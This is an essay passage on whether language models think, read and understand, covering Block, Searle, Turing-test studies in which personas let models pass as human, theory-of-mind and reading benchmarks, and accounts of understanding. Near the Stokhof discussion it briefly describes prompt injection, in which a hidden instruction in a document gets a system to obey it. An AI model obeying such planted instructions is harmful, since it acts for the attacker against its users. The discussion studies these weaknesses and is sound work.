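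Block considered the objection that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what a thing can do. He replied with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who had thought Jones a genius would change their mind on learning this, without feeling that they had changed the meaning of the word. Block concluded that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. If he is right, discovering how a machine works can overturn the judgement that it is intelligent without changing what "intelligent" means.

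This doesn't commit Block to saying that only things that work like us are intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His condition excludes only one way of producing answers, though he admits that he can't say exactly what the look-up machine lacks. He is also unsure what to say if people turned out to work like the machine, because "intelligence" might refer to whatever people do, and then the machine would be intelligent. His verdict therefore depends on the very plausible empirical claim that people don't work that way.

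One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A defender of this view would have to find something in the conversation that shows the machine is not intelligent. Its ignorance of recent events would not show this because, as Block points out, the programmers could have it imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

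Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that is not in the training data. More careful sceptics argue that the models can solve only problems similar to their training examples. Researchers can investigate this by giving the models unfamiliar problems and studying their mechanisms.

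### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made a more sweeping argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. Searle knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and copy out other characters in response. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He argued that:

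1. In the room, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

Searle's argument applies to any program that a person could carry out by hand. In principle that includes a language model, since someone with enough paper and time could do its arithmetic. Block's argument does not rule out a program that produces its answers in a better way, but Searle's does.

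The best-known reply is that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that he would then have two separate sets of abilities, and that something in him might understand Chinese even if the English speaker doesn't.

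Even after memorising the rules, Searle couldn't tell a friend in English what a Chinese story was about. This gap in his behaviour is a large part of what makes his ignorance obvious. Current language models can usually answer questions about a Chinese story and also summarise it in English. Searle would say that both languages are meaningless to the model. That may be true, but the contrast between his English and his Chinese doesn't show it.

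Others suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the person inside would only receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand. He held that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that a simulation doesn't reproduce those powers, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. He accepted that an artificial machine with the same powers could understand.

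On Searle's view, neither a behavioural test nor a complete description of a model's computations could be enough to show that it understands. A discovery about its causal powers might be enough, but Searle did not explain how to recognise the right ones. He knew that brains have them because he was aware of understanding English himself. Starting from one's own awareness is natural for pain but less convincing for understanding, because feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether one does.

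Beran observes that Searle and Block both assume we already know what thinking is and can check whether it is present. I find this a bigger problem for Searle. Block can explain that his machine deserves no credit because somebody else thought of each reply. Nobody thought of a language model's replies in advance, so that explanation doesn't apply to the model, and readers who don't share Searle's verdict on the room have little else to persuade them.

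### Models that pass

Neither philosopher expected his machine to be built, but models have since passed the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) was the first report, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is a fuller version that adds longer conversations.

 

In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which was the human. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 five-minute games. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment, 205 people played 396 games of fifteen minutes. The table gives the percentage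 of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

| AI system | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

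Interrogators who guessed at random would judge the machine to be the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%. Inattentive interrogators would also produce that result, so the experiment included ELIZA, which most interrogators could tell from a person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human nearly three times out of four, which is more often than the test requires.

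The interrogators rarely tested the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on the witness not knowing something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of people and machines.

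*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers set no time limit and, for comparison, also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the model in 36 of 37 games, but the man in only 16 of 37. Games against the model lasted about 14 minutes on average. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and GPT-5 passed in fifteen-minute games. The model and its instructions also differed, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

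Most reactions to the passes concerned the test rather than the concept of thinking. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures". Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 called for the test's retirement, mainly because people are so easy to fool. That is a reason to trust a pass less, but it doesn't change what thinking requires. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, gave a different reason, that language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Like Block, she treated how a system works as relevant to whether it thinks, though Millière and Buckner would say that she confused the training objective with what the trained model does.

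Even Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, don't rest their case on the test. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they treat adequate conversation as part of the lowest of three tiers of evidence and don't look for a single decisive test. Someone who had defined thinking as passing the test and gave up that definition once models passed would have revised the concept. But more than forty years earlier, Block had given philosophers a reason to reject that definition.

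### What a score says about an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying ability, which its behaviour may or may not show. GPT-4.5, for example, was judged human 36% of the time, but 73% when the researchers told it what kind of person to imitate. The model was the same both times, so the lower score understated how well it could imitate people. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to.

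Scores can also overstate an ability. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may rely on a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further findings can override.

These problems all affect a test's construct validity. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for cases where no accepted criterion defines the quality being tested. Researchers must then rely on a theory of that quality, which predicts what else people who have it can do, what they find difficult and which other tests they should pass. If these predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong. This is close to Chihara and Fodor's account of how physicists came to trust cloud-chamber tracks.

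An invented example shows how a result can weaken a test without changing the concept. Suppose 100 systems that have an ability and 100 that lack it take a test meant to measure that ability. If 95 of the first group and 5 of the second pass, then 95 of the 100 systems that pass have the ability. Someone who knows only that a system passed should therefore be 95% confident that it has the ability.

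Researchers then discover a trick that lets systems pass without the ability, and find that 60 of the 100 systems that lack it would pass. Now 155 systems pass, of which 95 have the ability, so the same score justifies only about 61% confidence. In general:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the ability ÷ pass rate without it)

Before the test, the odds that a system has the ability are 1 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by 19 in the first case, but by only about 1.6 in the second. A failure in the second case is still informative, since only 5 of the 45 systems that fail have the ability.

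Throughout the example, the same 100 systems have the ability, and only how strongly a pass counts as evidence of it has changed. Revising the concept of the ability would move systems between the group that has it and the group that doesn't. If Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether the 60 systems that use the trick have the ability, they can't agree on the test's error rate until they settle what the ability is.

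### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and use this to predict what they will do. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models one such story, in which a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label. Predicting what Sam thinks is inside requires separating what Sam believes from what is true.

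Kosinski reported in early 2023 that a version of GPT-3 released the previous November solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the tasks could make the model fail. When he changed the bag to transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. It made the same sort of mistake when Sam had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score.

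Kosinski's 2024 version of the study used much stricter tasks. Each combined false-belief stories with closely matched ones in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight versions right. The same GPT-3 model solved 20% of these tasks, while the newer GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. The GPT-3 model scored lower than before because the first test had let it succeed without keeping track of what Sam could see, much as the trick did in the invented example.

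Researchers have more recently used games instead of stories. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as 67 human players. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against increasingly sophisticated opponents, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed people.

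Recalling a familiar story is less help in these games, but a higher score still need not mean better mind-reading. Asking for predictions also improved the results of DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped these two models partly by making them less predictable.

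Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the players' choices, to see which players seemed to reason about the opponent's beliefs. This is more informative than counting points, but it still infers the strategy from behaviour. Interpretability researchers might find that GPT-5 wins by tracking patterns in its opponent's moves, without representing the opponent's beliefs. Someone who thinks theory of mind requires attributing beliefs would then deny that GPT-5 was using it, while someone who thinks it is skill at anticipating others would not. They couldn't settle that disagreement by having GPT-5 play more rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

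## Reading

Reading is easier to study than theory of mind, because researchers choose exactly what text a model receives and can change it to see what happens. Wittgenstein also treated reading as the simpler case when he turned to it partway through discussing understanding in *Philosophical Investigations*. He used the word "read" only for activities such as reading aloud, taking dictation and playing from a score, whether or not the person understands the text. Vinten (2013), in *§156*, quotes Peter Hacker's explanation that an example meant to clarify understanding must not already involve understanding.

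### The first word a pupil reads

Wittgenstein imagined a teacher training people to work as "reading-machines", turning written words into sounds. A new pupil makes a sound when he sees a word, and occasionally it is roughly right. An onlooker says the pupil is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. The pupil then keeps getting words right, and eventually the teacher says he can read. Was the teacher wrong about the early word? Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to ask which word the pupil read first, unless someone defined it, for example, as the first word in the first run of fifty correct ones.

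Many people will feel that something must have started happening inside the pupil at a definite moment. It might be a feeling, since a man who only pretends to read a Russian sentence he has memorised lacks the usual sensations of reading. But a drug might make a fluent reader feel as if he were reciting from memory while he read aloud a text he had never seen, and we would hardly conclude that he wasn't reading. Or it might be a new connection in the brain. Wittgenstein replied that people feel sure such a connection must exist though they know almost nothing about it, so their confidence doesn't come from evidence.

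A pupil who derives the sounds from the letters by a rule, like someone who has just learned the Cyrillic alphabet, is clearly reading. But it is unclear what counts as deriving. If he copies print into handwriting with the help of a table of letters, and always writes b for A and c for B, he is still deriving what he writes from the table. He could also change the rule each time he uses it, and Wittgenstein asked where the line would fall between that and writing at random. A feeling that the letters guide the pupil's voice doesn't explain what reading is either, because we normally learn what causes what from observation and experiment, and most people notice no such feeling when they read in the usual way. Wittgenstein concluded that "read" covers a family of cases, and that we apply different criteria in different circumstances.

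Hanna (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, takes Wittgenstein to hold that readers always let the letters guide them and consciously experience this guidance. Hanna also argues that only a living, conscious body can really read. That interpretation of Wittgenstein is hard to reconcile with the end of his discussion, where he tells us to read a few sentences normally and ask whether we had any experience of being guided, and warns us not to answer that we had it unconsciously.

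Wittgenstein's objections concern the feeling of being guided, so they leave open whether what a reader says must depend on the text. Another of his examples shows how to test for that dependence. A drugged man looks at five marks that belong to no known alphabet and reads them as ABOVE. Some people would say he was reading, and others would say he wasn't. Then someone shows him the same marks in reverse order, and he reads EVOBA. Wittgenstein thought that if the man kept this up in further tests, we would be inclined to say he had made up an alphabet and was reading by it. The tester only has to change the text and see whether the man's output changes to match, without examining his brain or asking about his feelings.

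Wittgenstein also mentioned a real machine that turns marks into sounds, much as a player piano does. We could say that it read only after certain parts had been wired together, so there would be a first word that it read. In the human reading-machines, only behaviour changed. A language model has something in common with both. Training changes its weights a little at a time, so "it began to read" may mean only that its behaviour changed, and no sentence counts as the first it read until somebody picks a threshold. But researchers can save copies of a model during training and look inside them. If they found a circuit that formed suddenly and carried information from a passage to an answer, they could date the start of reading by it, as with Wittgenstein's machine, though that would still be a choice about how to use the word "read".

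### Three senses of the word

People use "read" for much more than reading aloud. As Vinten points out, someone who asks whether you can read German usually wants to know whether you understand it. Affeldt (2026), in *As If I Could Read the Darkness*, lists pressure gauges, X-rays, faces, legal briefs and scripture among the things people read. Three senses matter for language models:

- Reading out is turning a text into speech or other output that the text controls. Software that reads web pages aloud to blind people does this.
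- Extracting is finding out what a text says, as when a travel agent gets a flight number from an email.
- Following is what a good reader of a novel or an argument does, which includes noticing what matters, connecting it with what came before, and judging whether it is believable or any good.

Few people dispute that machines can read text aloud. The experiments mostly test whether machines can extract information from a text, but reports about them often suggest that they show something closer to following the text.

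### Reading better than people

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known example, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, using their own words where possible. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a paragraph that contains the phrase "falls under gravity". The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for getting some of the right words. A simple word-matching method scored 20%, their best model 51% and people 86.8%.

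In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced models that beat the human score on a stricter measure, the percentage of answers that exactly match one given by a person. Alibaba's model scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, against 82.304 for people. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story about the results headlined *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the claim, partly because the human score came from workers who had about 24 seconds for each question and earned six cents for it. Some also lost marks on badly worded questions. When asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two chose the Parliament building. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained that the human score was meant to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people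 read. Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, told The Verge that the models were like a student who does well in tests without knowing the subject.

None of these objections requires a new idea of reading. The models really had become very good at extracting the right few words from a paragraph, but the headline presented this as a finding about reading in general.

### Taking the passage away

Later that year, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, asked how well models would do on reading tests if they couldn't use the passage. They paired questions with the wrong passages, or passages with the wrong questions, and trained models on these mismatched pairs. Where a model had to pick its answer from the passage, they put the possible answers in gibberish. The table gives some of the models' scores as percentages.

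| Benchmark | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the story. On one of the twenty tasks in bAbI, which are built from short computer-generated passages, a model without the passage scored 91% and a model with it scored 93%.

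The case against these benchmarks can be put in three steps:

1. A model that answers without access to a passage has not read it.
2. On some of these tests, such a model scores about as well as one with the passage.
3. So a high score on those tests does not show that a model has read anything.

The scores support only the second step. The first step is a claim about what "read" means, namely that the answer must depend on the text. It is hard to imagine anyone concluding from the scores that the models could read passages they never received.

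This condition was in use before models began to score well. Wittgenstein's teacher refuses to say that a beginner is reading when he guesses from the context or recites a passage he partly knows by heart. The CNN benchmark also relied on the condition, three years before Kaushik and Lipton's study. It replaced the names in news stories with anonymous labels so that models would have to use the passage instead of what they had learned about the people in it. Kaushik and Lipton therefore made an implicit condition explicit and showed that several tests didn't enforce it. In the terms used for the whale, this changes the evidence but not the concept of reading.

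The condition should be that a reader's answers come from the text on this occasion, so that she would give a different account of the passage if its content were different. We can't also require that she would fail without the text. A biologist who reads a passage about photosynthesis could have answered most questions on it without the passage, but she has still read it. For the same reason, the scores show that a model could have ignored the passage and still scored well, but not that the models with access to it did ignore it.

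Tests made for people have this problem too. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* that automated systems did significantly better than chance on such tests with only part of the passage, or none of it, by relying on general knowledge. A well-informed pupil could presumably do the same.

### Adding a sentence

Models scored very badly on SQuAD in Kaushik and Lipton's study when they lacked the passage or the question, which counted in the test's favor. But Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already found a different weakness. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, one paragraph included the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, John Elway. A model identified him correctly,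 but it answered "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

A program made these sentences by changing some words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar. With the most damaging of up to five such sentences, the average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's score also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but largely because using their worst result from several attempts counts more of their ordinary mistakes. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2% and the models averaged about 47%.

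These models did depend on the text, and the added sentences misled them because the models were so responsive to its words. So to count as extracting, an answer has to depend on what the text says about the question, not just on the text. People's high scores show that the answer was still clear from the paragraphs. A clerk who copied Jeff Dean's name onto a form about John Elway would be told to read the page again, so this condition wasn't new either.

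SQuAD's creators later released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021). A model can no longer assume that the paragraph contains the answer.

### Finding one line in a book

Current models can take in whole books, and developers have often tested this by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. If the question and the hidden sentence share distinctive words, a keyword search could find the sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) avoids such shared words. In one example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

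Small models still do poorly at this. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.2% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, against 77.0% on an ordinary question-answering test of the same length. *UNREAL* (2026) reports, in a result similar to Jia and Liang's, that passages chosen for their resemblance to the question lower NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages.

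A low score on NoLiMa doesn't show that a model hasn't read the text. Many people who have read a novel couldn't say which character lived near an opera house, and nobody denies that they read it. NoLiMa shows that easier tests exaggerated how well models find things in long texts. Requiring a perfect score on it would change the concept of reading and exclude most human readers.

A right answer to the Dresden question also depends partly on knowledge from outside the text. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa to separate that knowledge from what a model gets from the text. They asked models to cite the lines that supported each answer, in texts of up to a million characters. In one version, they hid two sentences in the text, for example one saying that a character is vegan and one saying that brandade is a fish dish. GPT-5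 cited the sentence about the character 95.1% of the time and the one about the food 98.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them 64.6% and 21.4% of the time. But a model that already knows what brandade is doesn't need the second sentence, so failing to cite it is weak evidence of poor reading.

Another version avoids this problem by using a false sentence. The text says that people make black coffee by brewing the beans in steamed whole milk, and that a character is lactose intolerant. A model that relies on the text should answer that this character can't drink black coffee. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their accuracy on such questions, though they cited the right lines less often. The open model GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 28% to 8%. The method is much the same as reversing the drugged man's marks. If a model keeps answering correctly, that is better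 evidence of extracting than any SQuAD score.

Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on real documents, which are messier, using 50 questions that required combining facts from several news articles. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every line on the official list of supporting lines for only 28%. Some of the missing citations may be harmless, since different lines can support the same answer. The researchers also warn that citing a line doesn't prove that the model used it. On 38 questions about research papers, marked by another language model, the newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.70 and 0.67, while GPT-5 averaged 0.61. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

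### Following a book

Tests of this kind give little evidence of whether a model can follow a text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) objects that a planted sentence is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it. For its own test, people who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. A model may need to connect events from many chapters to tell which is which. But each claim has a right answer, so the test leaves out questions on which careful readers can disagree, such as whether a character deserves forgiveness.

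Some literary scholars think language models already do this kind of reading. *Technologies of Literature* argues that the models develop interpretations and make judgements, although these may look unfamiliar to critics. It points out that counting has long been part of criticism. In 1927 the critic Caroline Spurgeon was already classifying some seven thousand metaphors and similes in Shakespeare's plays. But Spurgeon chose what to count and interpreted the totals herself, so her example shows that statistics can help a critic judge, without showing that producing statistics is a form of judgement.

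Researchers could still test for abilities that both sides count as part of following an argument. They could give a model an essay whose conclusion doesn't follow, ask only for a summary, and see whether the model mentions the problem. They could then repair the argument and check that the model no longer objects, to rule out that it objects to every essay. Hanna would still deny that a model that passed was reading, because it has no living body.

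## Understanding

If a teacher asks a pupil to summarize an essay and the pupil writes a note identifying the flaw in its argument, the teacher will conclude that the pupil understood the essay. A language model might write the same note. Whether the model understood the essay depends on what understanding is, and accounts of understanding differ on what evidence could show it.

### A table and a formula

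Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs in *Machine understanding* that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is about 9.8, so an object falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two. The formula ignores air resistance, and on one test the table scores 83% and the formula 76%. Two scientists agree about all these facts but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. One says the table does, because it scores higher, and the other says the formula does, because it captures how distance depends on time.

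Chen and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of account. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. On model-based accounts, it consists in what the system has inside, and performance is only indirect evidence of that. Someone with an ability-based account can still prefer the formula if the table has entries only for whole seconds, because the formula gives 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and the table has no answer. The two scientists would then agree about these programs for different reasons, and they might disagree about another pair.

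Many philosophers say that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, but this definition fits both families. James Woodward holds that grasping a connection means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, which an examiner can test by asking. Others require the system to represent the connection internally.

Some accounts of understanding also require a certain history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another patient is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. Anyone who says that the system understands only Alex is making understanding depend on its history.

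| What understanding requires | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|
| The ability to do certain things | Performance, especially on new cases |
| An internal model of the subject | Examining and altering the system's internal states |
| The right causal history | Training data and other contact with the subject |
| Certain experiences | No accepted measure |

Chen and colleagues also recommend that anyone who asks whether a system understands should specify the system and what it is supposed to understand. A model working alone is a different system from the same model with a person guiding it step by step, and "language" may mean grammar or the meanings of words. Specifying both would clear up many disputes, but not the one about falling objects, where the scientists have already done so.

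### Taking part in a practice

Stokhof follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability to do something correctly. Mental states and processes may accompany it, but they aren't the criterion for it. He calls understanding a "travelling concept", one that stays recognisably the same while taking on different features in different practices. Teachers judge a pupil's understanding of calculus by a different standard from the one mathematicians apply to each other. On this view, we can't say whether a model understands calculus until we know whom we are comparing it with and what the understanding is for.

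A machine can share an ability with people without counting as taking part in what they do. We can compare a sprinter's speed with a cheetah's, but we don't treat the cheetah as a competitor. Stokhof adds two conditions. One is that the activity must be close to core human concerns. Chess enthusiasts were shocked when the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but most people don't play chess. Far more people hold conversations and write letters, so ChatGPT had a greater effect.

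The other condition is autonomy, which for Stokhof means unpredictability that other people can make sense of. A pocket calculator gives answers that its user could not have predicted, but it follows rules that people wrote. A lottery machine is unpredictable, but there is no reason behind any particular number it draws. A good conversational partner changes the subject or suggests a new way of looking at the current one, and we can work out why. Stokhof does not credit his watch with understanding. It reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill.

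The condition about human concerns seems to explain when people start to care whether a machine understands, rather than whether it does. If everyone lost interest in calculus, the people who understood it yesterday would still understand it. Autonomy is a better candidate for a condition on understanding, because researchers can test for it. Stokhof suspects that current systems lack autonomy because they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document and the system obeys it while working on a different task. He thinks people resist such tricks because they can reflect on other people's motives. But fraudsters regularly get employees to send money by posing as their boss, so the difference between people and these systems looks like one of degree.

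### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

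Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language. They see no way for a system that receives only the words to work out what speakers intend.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach a similar conclusion about what models write:

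1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intention.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of those kinds.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

If arguments like these are sound, no text-only test could be enough to show that a model understands, because the arguments apply even to perfect answers.

One reply is that the octopus example relies on a failure that current chatbots no longer show. They can suggest how to fend off a bear with sticks, because their training text includes a lot of writing about both. Bender and Koller can answer that their octopus had only two islanders to learn from, and that the reader gives the chatbot's advice its meaning. But as with the Chinese Room, the octopus's ignorance seemed obvious largely because of the gap in behaviour.

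Another reply concerns contact with the world. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can talk about him because we learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to him. Chen and colleagues report the argument that models are connected to Napoleon, and to strawberries, in the same way, through the people who wrote their training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deferring to other speakers can replace intentions. The dispute is then whether using a name as others use it requires an intention to do so, or only a settled tendency to follow their usage and accept correction.

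*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* treats understanding a language as the flexible ability to perform a wide variety of linguistic tasks and adapt to new ones without help. It rejects the demand for anything beyond this competence. By this standard, the models of 2022 did not yet understand language, but they came surprisingly close. Anyone who accepts this account can count later gains in flexibility as evidence of understanding, whereas Bender and Koller can't, at least for models trained only on text.

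Both arguments also have a limited scope. Many recent models train on images as well as text, so an argument about models that receive only words doesn't cover them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a conclusion only about what a model writes, so the model might still understand the sentences it receives. They accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, so an office manager could agree with them and still use the model to answer letters.

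### Defining a rhyme scheme

Anyone who accepts behavioural evidence still has to decide which tests to trust. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams designed for people can fail to measure understanding when models take them. They asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

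An exam covers only a few of the questions that someone who understands a concept should be able to answer. It works because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. For example, suppose that pupils who get ABAB wrong always confuse it with AABB or ABBA. A teacher then needs to ask only for a definition, because both mistakes would show up in the answer. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument generalises this:

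1. An exam can show that a person understands a concept because the usual human misunderstandings lead to wrong answers on it.
2. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does.
3. It may then answer every question on the exam correctly and still not understand the concept.
4. So the exam is a valid test of models only if they misunderstand as people do.

They call passing this way "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

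To find out how common it is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to pick out examples of the concept, produce examples and edit them. They scored failures on a scale from 0, for no mistakes, to 1, for doing no better than chance. The models averaged 0.55 at picking out examples and 0.40 at each of the other tasks. Picking out examples was a yes-or-no task, so 0.55 corresponds to a wrong answer about 27% of the time.

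These models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of candidates.

Mancoridis and colleagues change what counts as good evidence of understanding, but not what it takes to understand. They assume that anyone who understands ABAB can use it as well as define it. Most people would agree, although humans can also have one of two related abilities without the other. Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, and a good critic may be unable to write a decent novel. GPT-4o's mistake seems alien because the model had both pieces of knowledge it needed and the task was so easy.

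In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object to the comparison with fake villages because there was something behind the model's front. It could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the bad rhyme. It might have had no mechanism for keeping to a rhyme scheme when it wrote, or it might have had one that the request didn't activate, that worked on the wrong information, or that other mechanisms overrode. We can't tell from the bad poem which happened.

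### Three tiers

Researchers can sometimes examine a language model's internals to find out whether it understands. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding is a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects, and base each tier on findings from mechanistic interpretability.

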